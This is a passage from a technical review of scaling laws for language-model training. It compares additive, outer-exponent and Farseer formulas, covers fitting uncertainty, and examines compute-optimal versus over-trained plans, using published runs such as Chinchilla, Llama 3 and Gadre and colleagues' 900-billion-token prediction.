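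### Near-equal fits on published runs

Different laws can fit the same runs even when the runs cover many ratios of tokens to parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied four published sets: the equal-compute runs of Chinchilla and Llama 3, an open suite called Delphi, and a set of models from Apple with 17 million to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the additive law to each set with the standard procedure, from 3,125 starting points. Then they searched for other constants whose total penalty was no higher than that fit's, and kept the laws that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, for models at 20 tokens per parameter.

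These extreme laws disagree by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, about how much compute a target loss requires.

Some of that disagreement comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and a loose threshold admits more laws. More starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs a search from 32 points found a better fit than one from 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the penalties over the runs and kept the optimizer's default stopping rule. Averaging made the original Chinchilla fit stop too early, so running the optimizer to convergence might give a narrower range on the same data.

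They show with an artificial example that better optimization would not remove the problem entirely. They generated ten losses at budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, added 2% noise, and fitted a law in compute alone, $E + A/C^{\alpha}$. Two fits whose penalties differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates of the compute needed at 300 times the range that differed by a factor of 75. They designed the data to fit several laws, so the example proves that this can happen but not that it is common.

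### The branch-and-bound guarantee

To find out how far a fit is from the best one, Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of constants at a time. It starts by rewriting each term. For the size term,

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = c\,r^{s}, \qquad c = \frac{A}{N_{\min}^{\alpha}}, \quad r = e^{-\alpha}, \quad s = \ln\frac{N}{N_{\min}}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest model in the data. Since $s$ is never negative for these runs, raising $c$ or $r$ can only raise the predicted losses. The same holds for the data term and for $E$.

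A box is a range for each of the five constants. For a given run, setting all five to their lower limits gives the lowest loss that any law in the box can predict, and setting them to their upper limits gives the highest. If the measured loss lies outside this interval, every law in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. The average penalty for these unavoidable errors is a lower bound on the average penalty of any law in the box.

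The algorithm discards a box if its floor is above the best penalty found so far. Otherwise it may cut the box in two and compute a new floor for each half. The floors get tighter as the boxes shrink. The algorithm stops when the best penalty found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining floor. This proves that no law in the searched range fits better by more than the tolerance. Ordinary optimization from a grid of starting points cannot prove this, however fine the grid.

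A related search finds the highest and lowest predictions among all near-optimal laws. For the artificial example, which has three constants, it took less than a minute to find each one. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of constants, and for the five-constant law at tight tolerances it exceeded the researchers' computing budget. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme laws, so the true ranges for the same penalty thresholds are at least as wide.

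### Prediction bands and confidence intervals

The band between the highest and lowest predictions covers every law whose penalty is below a cutoff that the researcher picked. It should not be read as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment, and picking a cutoff this way does not establish how often the band would capture it.

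A statistical cutoff for which laws fit well enough would depend on the amount of data. With ordinary squared errors, 240 runs and five constants, an approximate 95% confidence region contains all the laws whose total error is within about 5% of the minimum. With ten runs and three constants, it includes laws whose total error is almost three times the minimum. A band of fits within 1% of the best, as in the artificial example, could therefore be much narrower than a confidence interval.

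The band also treats the measured losses as fixed, but each comes from one training run with one random seed, so repeating the runs could shift the whole band. Finally, the band contains only laws of the assumed form. The artificial data came from two power laws joined at a bend, with no irreducible loss. At $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, the guaranteed band for the fitted formula runs from 0.12 to 0.24, but the curve that generated the data is at about 0.045, far outside the band even though the guarantee holds.

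Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined sampling error by fitting separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Far beyond the data, the predicted loss is mostly irreducible loss, so errors in that estimate carry over into the prediction.

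The same uncertainty affected their comparison of two model designs, one with normalization layers before each block of computation and one with them after. In the extrapolation, the second design eventually overtook the first if each had its own irreducible loss, but the first stayed ahead if both shared one value. The small runs were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

Bootstrapping captures part of the sampling error. But *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it understates the uncertainty of a prediction, because it measures the spread of the fitted curve and not the spread of new runs around it. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, in which the researcher sets aside some runs, records the errors of the law's predictions for them, and uses the distribution of these errors to set the interval for a new run. The reserved runs have to lie in the direction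 of the extrapolation. The method assumes that the errors on the new run will resemble those on the reserved runs, which is harder to defend the further the new run is from both the fitted and the reserved runs.

### Separate laws for different optimizers

Poorly determined constants are especially misleading when researchers compare them across training methods. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW and four newer optimizers, at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted a separate additive law for each optimizer, then repeated each fit, leaving out one run at a time.

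The predictions were accurate even though the constants were poorly determined. For AdamW, $A$ was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. For the SOAP optimizer, it was 2,175 with a standard deviation of 4,723. The coefficients and exponents varied together along curves on which $A/N^{\alpha}$ stays constant. At 274 million parameters, in the middle of the size range, raising $\alpha$ by 0.03 leaves the size term unchanged if $A$ rises by a factor of 1.8. The large uncertainty in $A$ therefore comes mostly from a modest uncertainty in $\alpha$, which is magnified because $A$ is the size term extrapolated to a model with one parameter. This uncertainty has little effect on predictions within the range of the data, but it makes comparing $A$ between optimizers meaningless.

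Volkova and colleagues blame the form of the law and the narrow range of model sizes and token counts. Kricheli and colleagues add that the four ratios fail their test.

The remedy is to estimate fewer constants. Volkova and colleagues fit all five for AdamW, keep them fixed, and give every other optimizer just two factors:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}$$

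A value of 2 for $\rho_D$ means the optimizer gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two. $\rho_N$ is the equivalent factor for parameters. Both factors must be fixed at 1 for AdamW, the reference, because $A$ and $\rho_N$ could otherwise trade off as before.

On models with the OLMo architecture, $\rho_N$ was 0.95 or 0.96 for all four newer optimizers, while $\rho_D$ ranged from 1.55 to 2.57. By this measure, their advantage is almost entirely in the use of data. The size of this advantage varied with the setup. For Muon, one of the four, $\rho_D$ was 2.08 on these models and 1.41 on Llama-style models trained on different text.

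When Volkova and colleagues fitted both kinds of law to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion, the shared exponents cut the squared error by more than half. This is good evidence that the separate fits were too flexible, but weaker evidence that the exponents really are the same. On the OLMo-style models, the shared law had fit errors of about $3\times10^{-4}$ for the newer optimizers, compared with 1 to $2\times10^{-5}$ in the separate fits the study reports. The study's theory is also evidence against shared exponents, because in a simplified quadratic problem, accelerated gradient descent improves on the plain version by changing the exponent of the data term. Volkova and colleagues reconcile this with their formula by assuming a nonlinear conversion between the theoretical loss and the measured one.

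Sharing constants does not always help. When Lourie and colleagues forced $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be equal within a single law, the predictions got slightly better on their largest models but worse on the intermediate ones.

### Choosing runs under a budget

A researcher with a limited budget can start by spreading out the ratios of tokens to parameters. Kricheli and colleagues suggest picking a lowest ratio, finding the smallest spread that passes their test, and dividing the runs evenly between the two ends. Their example has 20 runs, half at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400. Ratios in between do less to separate $A$ from $B$, though they would help show where the additive formula fails. Training at ratio $k$ takes $6kN^{2}$ compute, so the same model needs 20 times as much compute at 400 as at 20.

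Small models also need more tuning than researchers usually give them. Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings at each model size and fitted a law to the best results. They got no usable law with 4 or 16 settings per size, and an accurate one only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The extra small runs take little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

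One proposal, not yet tried, is to divide the tuning runs to minimize the error at the target scale. The smallest models get the most runs. Models near the middle of the size range need less tuning, because an error there tilts the fitted line less than an error at either end.

Other researchers let an algorithm choose each run based on the previous results. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps several plausible fits at once. For each candidate run, it estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about the large models of interest. That uncertainty includes both the spread within each fit and the disagreement between fits. The method then divides the expected reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4 and picks the run with the highest score.

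They tested it on 65 laws from eight kinds of scaling study, using existing runs. It used 10% of the total training compute for six of the eight kinds and 50% for the other two. The figures below are averages over the eight kinds. A score of 1 means perfect prediction of the high-compute held-out runs, and 0 means no better than guessing their average loss.

| Runs used for the fit | Average score |
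|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 0.79 |
| All runs | 0.71 |
| Most expensive half | 0.61 |
| Cheapest half | 0.32 |

Fitting to every run did worse than fitting to a selection. Li and colleagues attribute this to imperfect formulas, because if small and large runs follow slightly different trends, extra small runs pull the fit away from the region that matters. Most of the gain seems to come from targeting that region, since a simpler rule that did so using only the current best fit averaged 0.77. The method cannot predict a sudden change of trend that appears in neither the small runs nor the formula.

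*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) similarly directs training compute to the models most likely to lie on the compute-optimal frontier. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) also search over training settings, but they fit laws whose only variable is compute. Their algorithm starts with the runs that use the least compute, moves to larger budgets step by step, and uses a statistical model to predict results for the combinations it hasn't trained.

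In replays of existing experiments, Jha and colleagues used 10 to 100 times less compute than the full grid and came close to the law fitted to it. With 1% of the compute, their predicted losses at $10^{29}$ FLOP differed from that law's by 1.6% on average. This measures agreement with another extrapolation, which may be wrong at that scale. An error of 1.6% would also matter for planning, because on a loss of 2 nats it is about 0.03 nats, more than the difference in loss between the Gopher-sized plan and the optimal one.

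## Whether the additive formula is the right one

More runs and a better optimizer can improve the estimates of the additive law's constants, but they can't fix the formula if its form is wrong. The law assumes that the benefit of more text doesn't depend on model size. Several large sets of runs contradict this assumption, though researchers disagree about what should replace it.

### What additivity rules out

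In the additive law, the slope of the loss with respect to data is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = -\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta+1}}$$

$N$ does not appear in it, so differentiating again with respect to $N$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial N\,\partial D} = 0$$

The same is true of any law that adds a function of $N$ to a function of $D$. A rough check takes four runs, with a small and a large model each trained on the same two amounts of text. Under additivity, the extra text lowers both models' loss by the same number of nats. If it lowers the large model's loss more, the mixed derivative is negative, and size and data reinforce each other.

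The assumption does little harm to a law fitted and used near the compute-optimal line. Take a reference point $(N_0, D_0)$ on that line, and let $x = \ln(N/N_0)$ and $y = \ln(D/D_0)$. The simplest interaction that an additive law leaves out is a term $cxy$, and

$$xy = \frac{x^2 + y^2}{2} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{2}$$

The first fraction is itself a function of $N$ plus a function of $D$, so an additive law can roughly absorb it. The second depends only on a run's ratio of tokens to parameters, and it grows with the square of that ratio's distance from the reference ratio on a logarithmic scale. With a reference of 20 tokens per parameter, the error at 1,000 is about 32 times the error at 40. If $c$ is negative, the additive law predicts too low a loss both above and below the reference ratio, including for heavily over-trained small models.

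### A single outer exponent

The smallest change that creates a suitable interaction is to raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the additive law. With $E = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ it is the coupled formula that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which the outer exponent was 0.103. If $Z$ stands for the sum in brackets, the mixed derivative is

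$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial N\,\partial D} = \gamma(\gamma-1)\,Z^{\gamma-2}\,\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha+1}}\,\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta+1}}$$

For an outer exponent between 0 and 1, only $\gamma - 1$ is negative, so extra text is worth more to a larger model.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple used this form in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) to predict the losses of teacher models, the models whose outputs a small model learns from in distillation. They fitted it to 73 ordinary training runs, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens, and got an outer exponent of 0.452. The errors were about 1% or less, even when they extrapolated from weaker models to stronger ones. The fitted law predicts that going from 250 to 500 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.020 nats for a model with 200 million parameters and by 0.039 for one with 10 billion.

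Busbridge and colleagues report that their formula fits and extrapolates significantly better than versions with $\gamma$ or $\beta$ fixed at 1, but they give no errors for those versions. They suggest that the way they scale learning rates and initial parameters with model size may be why. Their confidence intervals also look too narrow. The 90% interval for $A$ runs from 3,346 to 3,360, although $A$ is usually one of the least certain constants. In the Chinchilla study, intervals this narrow came from an optimizer that had hardly moved from its starting point.

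The outer exponent does not change the formula for the compute-optimal plan. The loss is lowest where $Z$ is lowest, so the condition $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$ still holds, and only the fitted constants differ. At Gopher's budget, Apple's constants imply about 15 tokens per non-embedding parameter, close to the 18 from the refitted additive law.

### Farseer

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, let both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with model size. Their law, Farseer, has nine constants:

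$$L = h(N) + \frac{b(N)}{D^{\,p(N)}}$$

$$h = e^{-0.021N^{0.169}-0.091}, \qquad b = e^{88.01N^{-0.1}-6.287}, \qquad p = e^{-0.124N^{0.123}+0.424}$$

Here $L$ is in bits per character instead of nats per token. The exponent $p$ falls from about 0.42 for a 200-million-parameter model to 0.21 for a 6.4-billion-parameter one. The larger model still gains more from extra text, because its data term starts out larger. Going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers its loss by about 0.013 bits per character, compared with 0.006 for the smaller model.

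The researchers trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million H100 GPU hours. To fit the law, they first subtracted the loss at $\sqrt{2}D$ tokens from the loss at $D$ tokens for each model size, which cancels the part that depends only on size. On logarithmic axes, these differences lie close to a straight line, whose slope and height give $p$ and $b$ for that size. They then fitted smooth curves through the values for all sizes, and fitted $h$ to the remaining loss.

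On held-out runs, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law. This is an 81% reduction in error. Li and colleagues report it as a 433% reduction, but 433% is how much larger the additive law's error is.

The advantage depends on the fitting procedure and on how parameters are counted, as well as on the formula. Fitting all nine constants at once, from more than 30,000 starting points, made the errors about ten times as large. Including the embeddings in $N$ more than quadrupled the error on the 25.1-billion-parameter model. The formula also behaves oddly at its limits. As $N$ grows without bound, the predicted loss falls to about 0.002 bits per character, however little text the model has seen. Nobody plans models of that size, but the formula is clearly a description of the runs it was fitted to and offers no theory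 of what happens outside their range.

### Three formulas on the same runs

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested additivity without first choosing a formula. They fitted small polynomial patches to neighboring runs from the Farseer study and used each patch to estimate the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to model size $N$ and data $D$. This derivative is zero under any additive formula, but they found it was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative. The interaction is weak, since the slope of the loss with respect to size shrinks roughly as $N^{-1.3}$ but varies with data only as about $D^{0.13}$.

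They then proposed the outer-exponent formula as a general scaling law, under the name Skaling. Adding a product term, $G/(N^{\mu}D^{\nu})$, to the additive law instead would require a negative $G$ to match the observed sign. The formula could then predict that a model trained on little text gets worse as it gets bigger.

To compare the three laws, they fitted each with the same optimizer and penalty on the Farseer runs, 134 runs of their own at Meta, and the recovered Chinchilla runs. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss on held-out runs.

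| Runs | Held-out runs | Additive | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Larger models | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer | More tokens | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
| Farseer | Far beyond both | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Meta | Larger models | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| Meta | More tokens | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
| Meta | Far beyond both | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |
| Chinchilla | Larger models | 1.16% | 1.23% | 1.28% |
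| Chinchilla | More tokens | 0.63% | 1.12% | 0.51% |

The best evidence for Skaling comes from the two "more tokens" rows for the Farseer and Meta runs, which are based on 66 and 33 held-out runs and are the most relevant to over-training. The largest improvement, from 5.17% to 0.70%, is based on only three runs. On the Chinchilla runs, the two laws are about equally accurate, and the fitted outer exponent is 0.77, much closer to the additive value of 1 than the 0.41 and 0.31 fitted on the other two sets.

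Farseer does worse than the additive law in most rows, which is hard to reconcile with its original results. Videau and colleagues also tried the staged fitting procedure, but it didn't improve predictions significantly. However, their test withheld many of the largest models and longest runs, and the staged procedure needs evenly spaced token counts at every model size. Farseer may therefore work well when the grid of model sizes and token counts is complete, but poorly when it has gaps.

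Some of the additive law's error comes from how it is fitted rather than from its shape. In another experiment, the Meta researchers fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, so that $E$ canceled, and estimated $E$ afterwards. This cut the additive law's error on the most distant Farseer runs from 2.46% to 0.79%, well below Skaling's. But it raised the error on runs with more tokens, and the additive law still missed by 3.67% on Meta's most distant runs.

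A separate test shows that the additive law can predict poorly even near the compute-optimal line. The researchers grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter, fitted each law to the lower-compute runs at all ratios together, and predicted the 112 runs that used the most compute. The additive law did worst at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, with an error of 3.47%, compared with 1.52% at lower ratios and 1.94% at higher ones. Skaling's error stayed below 0.9% in all three groups. A large model trained on a lot of text can be on the compute-optimal line and still be in a far corner of the grid of model and data sizes. An additive law fitted to runs at many ratios can't match that corner without fitting the other runs less well.

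The additive law also needs more of the grid to predict accurately. Videau and colleagues fitted only the grid's edges, meaning small models trained on any amount of text and models of any size trained on little text. These runs took about a tenth of the compute of the full Farseer grid and a fifth of Meta's. On the most distant runs, Skaling's error was 1.5% for Farseer and 1.2% for Meta, while the additive law's was 9.8% and 14.6%.

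The choice of formula can reverse the planning advice on whether tokens per parameter should rise or fall with compute. In Li and colleagues' fit, the best ratio rises steadily. In Skaling's fit to the same family of runs, it falls as $C^{-0.11}$, and it falls slightly faster in two estimates that use the measured slopes without a formula for the loss. At $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, almost 5,000 times the largest run on the main grid, the estimated best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive fit and 20 to 40 under Skaling and the slope estimates. On Meta's own runs, however, the best ratio under Skaling rises with compute, so the direction evidently depends on the data and the training recipe as well as the formula.

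### Regression without a formula

Ordinary regression methods can fit the loss surface without assuming any scaling formula. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tried this on the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, leaving out the same five outliers as Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted the additive law, a small neural network and a kernel regression, which estimates the loss at a point mainly from nearby runs. They trained each method on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits. Compared with the additive law, the neural network and the kernel regression nearly halved the average squared error on the test runs, so the typical error was a little under 30% lower.

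Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up the additive formula in favor of neural network or kernel regressions. That is reasonable for interpolation, which is mostly what a random split tests, because the test runs lie among the training runs. Beyond the largest run, the prediction depends on the design of the network or kernel, with no data to correct it. Even within the range of the data, the flexible fit changes the best model size very little. The best size grows with compute as $C^{0.48}$, compared with $C^{0.51}$ under the additive law.

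They also fitted a separate power law in $D$ for each model size. The typical error was 0.009 nats, against 0.022 for the additive law, and the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. They take this as evidence that the data exponent varies with model size. But the losses were read from a color bar that is accurate only to about 0.01 nats, so the separate curves may partly fit errors in those readings. Exponents estimated from a few runs each would also scatter even if the true exponent were constant. The Farseer runs are better evidence because their exponent changes smoothly with model size.

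### Extra constants and other laboratories' runs

An outer exponent makes it harder to determine the constants of a law. If every run has the same ratio $k$ of tokens to parameters and $\alpha = \beta$, the formula reduces to

$$L = E + \left(A + Bk^{-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma} N^{-\alpha\gamma}$$

Only the product $\alpha\gamma$ affects how the loss falls with size, so we can't tell a coupled law from an additive one using the runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* similarly warns that an interaction term adds another poorly determined combination of constants. Every additive law is an outer-exponent law with $\gamma = 1$, so at the same penalty cutoff, letting $\gamma$ vary can widen but not narrow the range of predictions that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among near-equal fits.

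The outer exponent is well determined on grids with many ratios. When Videau and colleagues refitted Skaling to different subsets of the runs, $\gamma$ varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02 on the full Farseer and Meta grids. The irreducible loss is less certain. On the Farseer runs, it fell from 0.45 bits per character in the additive fit to 0.03 in the Skaling fit. Videau and colleagues don't interpret this drop as a sign that loss can fall almost to zero. A smaller outer exponent makes the reducible loss decline more slowly, which looks much like a higher irreducible loss until models are far larger than any in the data. Better predictions at four times the size are therefore only weak evidence of better predictions at a thousand times.

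The strength of the interaction may also depend on tuning. Videau and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count, and they warn that a badly tuned grid could hide or distort the interaction. Differences in tuning might explain part of the difference between their runs and Chinchilla's. The type of text also seems to matter, since the outer exponent was 0.77 on Farseer's code runs, the same as for Chinchilla.

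In an outside check, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, 2026) found that formulas in which model size and data interact were particularly effective at describing both under-trained and over-trained models. They trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and tried at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size and token count. The runs reach about 6,300 tokens per parameter, so they cover the ratios that matter for over-training, but only in small models.

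## Predicting loss for over-trained models

As the first section explained, a smaller model saves compute on every token it processes after training. If $T$ is the number of those tokens, the model's lifetime compute is about

$$C_{\text{life}} = 6ND + 2NT$$

Sardana and colleagues fix the loss the model must reach and look for the $N$ and $D$ that reach it with the least lifetime compute.

### How serving moves the best model size

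Making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of everything, training and serving. The lost quality has to come from extra tokens, which add only to training compute. At the best plan the saving and the extra cost are equal, and under the additive law that gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \left(1 + \frac{T}{3D}\right)\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

When $T = 0$, this is the compute-optimal condition from the first section. If the model will process three times as many tokens in service as in training, the factor in brackets is 2, and the developer should accept a larger size term in exchange for a smaller data term. The adjustment depends on the ratio of $T$ to $D$, so serving a few billion tokens hardly changes the plan for a model trained on a trillion.

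Sardana and colleagues prove that the equations have no general closed-form solution for $T > 0$, so they solve them numerically. The table gives numerical solutions using the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. Every plan reaches a loss of 1.974 nats, the same as the compute-optimal model at Gopher's budget. The last column compares each plan's lifetime compute with that of the 72-billion-parameter plan in the top row.

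| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | – |
| 1 trillion | 57 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 3.7 trillion | 110 | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 625 | 61% |

However heavy the use, the best size never falls below about 10.6 billion parameters, the smallest that could reach this loss under the law.

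Sardana and colleagues' own figures show a smaller shift. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend training a 41.6-billion-parameter model on 7.9 trillion tokens, which saves 12%. They used nearly the original Chinchilla constants, under which the 70-billion-parameter model already trains on 4.26 trillion tokens, so serving is a smaller part of the total than in the refit.

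Counting operations also understates the case for small models. Generating text uses much less of a chip's capacity than training does, because the model produces tokens one after another. Sardana and colleagues assume that training runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed and generation at 1%. Even after allowing for cheaper chips and 8-bit arithmetic in serving, an operation costs more than 15 times as much in generation as in training. For 2 trillion served tokens, the standard 70-billion-parameter plan uses only 1.3% more compute than the plan that uses the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest plan. Among their cases for matching models of 30 billion parameters or more, the highest ratio is about 1,400 training tokens per parameter. In that case, the cheapest way to match a 30-billion-parameter model while serving 17.5 billion requests is to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on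 12.1 trillion tokens. These savings depend heavily on the 1% figure.

*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) objects that the method requires an estimate of how many tokens a model will generate over its life, which nobody knows before training. But even a tenfold error does limited harm. Under the plans in the table, a developer who prepares for 10 trillion tokens and serves 1 trillion uses about 18% more compute than necessary, and one who makes the opposite mistake uses about 20% more. A harder problem is that demand may depend on the choice of model. Sardana and colleagues assume that equally good models get the same requests, but they note that a smaller one may attract more because it answers faster.

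Developers now also generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, cites both this and deployment as reasons for over-training, and estimates that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### The loss curve at a fixed ratio

To choose such a plan, a developer has to predict the loss of a model at hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. The additive law makes a simple prediction about this. Fix the ratio at $k = D/N$. Since $C = 6ND$, the budget then determines both quantities:

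$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6k}}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{kC}{6}}$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, substituting these into the law gives

$$L = E + \left(A\,k^{\alpha/2} + B\,k^{-\alpha/2}\right)\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-\alpha/2}$$

The ratio of tokens to parameters appears only in the coefficient, so loss above $E$ falls with compute at the same rate, $C^{-\alpha/2}$, for every ratio. On logarithmic axes, runs at 20 and at 640 tokens per parameter should therefore lie on parallel lines, with the over-trained line higher.

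At $m$ times the best ratio, the loss above $E$ is $\frac{1}{2}(m^{\alpha/2} + m^{-\alpha/2})$ times its value at the optimum, which gives the distance between the lines. With an exponent of 0.35, over-training by a factor of 32 raises the loss above $E$ by 19%, and the over-trained model needs 2.7 times the compute to match the optimal model's loss. For a factor of 100, the figures are 34% and 5.4 times. Under this law, these penalties don't depend on model size.

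When the exponents differ, the size term falls as $C^{-\alpha/2}$ and the data term as $C^{-\beta/2}$. Their sum is not a power law, and its slope moves towards the smaller exponent as compute grows. Over-training shrinks the data term, so at a high token-to-parameter ratio the slope is closer to $\alpha/2$ even at low compute.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) write that the exponent stays constant under over-training even if $\alpha \neq \beta$. This is true only at a fixed multiple of the best token-to-parameter ratio, which changes with compute when the exponents differ. Both loss terms then fall as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. At a fixed ratio, they instead fall as $C^{-\alpha/2}$ and $C^{-\beta/2}$. With the refitted constants, these three exponents are 0.178, 0.174 and 0.183, so the distinction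 hardly matters. With the rounded Chinchilla constants, they are 0.154, 0.17 and 0.14, and a straight line fitted at one fixed ratio would gradually become inaccurate.

### Eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens

Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That takes $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly more than Gopher. The refitted constants give

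$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(8\times10^{9})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.5\times10^{13})^{0.3658}} = 1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.0316 = 2.022$$

The optimal split of the same compute is a model with 81 billion parameters trained on 1.48 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.968 nats. Over-training raises the predicted loss by 0.054 nats, to 2.022. With an optimal split, less than a fifth of the compute would be enough to reach that loss, by training 34 billion parameters on 0.64 trillion tokens.

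The small model uses about 52 billion fewer FLOP per served token than that 34-billion-parameter model, so it makes up for its extra training compute after serving about 11 trillion tokens. But to be the best of all plans that reach the same loss, it would have to serve about 190 trillion tokens, if a served FLOP costs the same as a training FLOP. It would need to serve far fewer if generation is as expensive as Sardana and colleagues assume.

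These estimates extrapolate far beyond the Chinchilla runs. The model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports a maximum of 341 among those runs. The longest run used about 500 billion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the model's total. With unrounded constants, the original Chinchilla fit gives a penalty of 0.033 nats for the same choice, while the refit gives 0.054.

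### Predicting a 900-billion-token run from five small ones

Gadre and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether small runs can predict the loss of over-trained models. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, on three collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). No run repeated any data.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* assumes equal exponents and fits the fixed-ratio formula above, which has four constants. The default fit used only five runs. Four trained models with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained the 11-million-parameter model on 320 tokens per parameter. The five runs took $2.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP in total.

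From the five small runs, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, about 640 tokens per parameter. That run took over 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together. The predicted loss on held-out C4 text was off by 0.7%. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and errors on C4 text were low for most of the other runs.

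An error of 0.7% of the total loss is impressively small for a fit with one more data point than constants. But for the 8-billion-parameter example, it would be 0.014 nats, or 7% of the loss above $E$. A developer would need about 45% more compute to lower the loss by that much.

The 300-fold reduction in compute also excludes the search for good architectures and training settings. For that search, Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 models of up to about 500 million parameters, then kept four that followed the overall trend closely.

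The test's main limitation is that it extrapolated almost entirely in model size and compute. The fit already included a run at 320 tokens per parameter, so the prediction at 640 only doubled the ratio. The test is good evidence that loss stays predictable as over-trained models grow, but it provides little evidence about ratios far beyond those in the fit.

The same fits also imply implausibly low optimal ratios of 3.4, 7.4 and 5.9 tokens per parameter on the three text collections. In the actual runs, models at 5 tokens per parameter did clearly worse than the best, while anything between 10 and 80 came close to it. Gadre and colleagues suspect this happened because every run in the fit had a ratio of at least 20, and because they tuned their settings at 20. A law can evidently predict over-trained losses to within 1% and still be wrong about how far they are above the loss at the best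 ratio.

Prediction error also depends on the test text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, the error on held-out RedPajama text was 15.4%. Its loss was lower than predicted, perhaps because its long training run included near-duplicates of the test passages. Predictions for models trained on English C4 and tested on computer code were often poor at large sizes and ratios. On German text, surprisingly, the error never exceeded 7.6%.

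*Benchmark scores.* To get from loss to benchmarks, Gadre and colleagues fitted a second formula, in which the average error rate on 17 tasks approaches a ceiling exponentially as the loss rises:

$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - c\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

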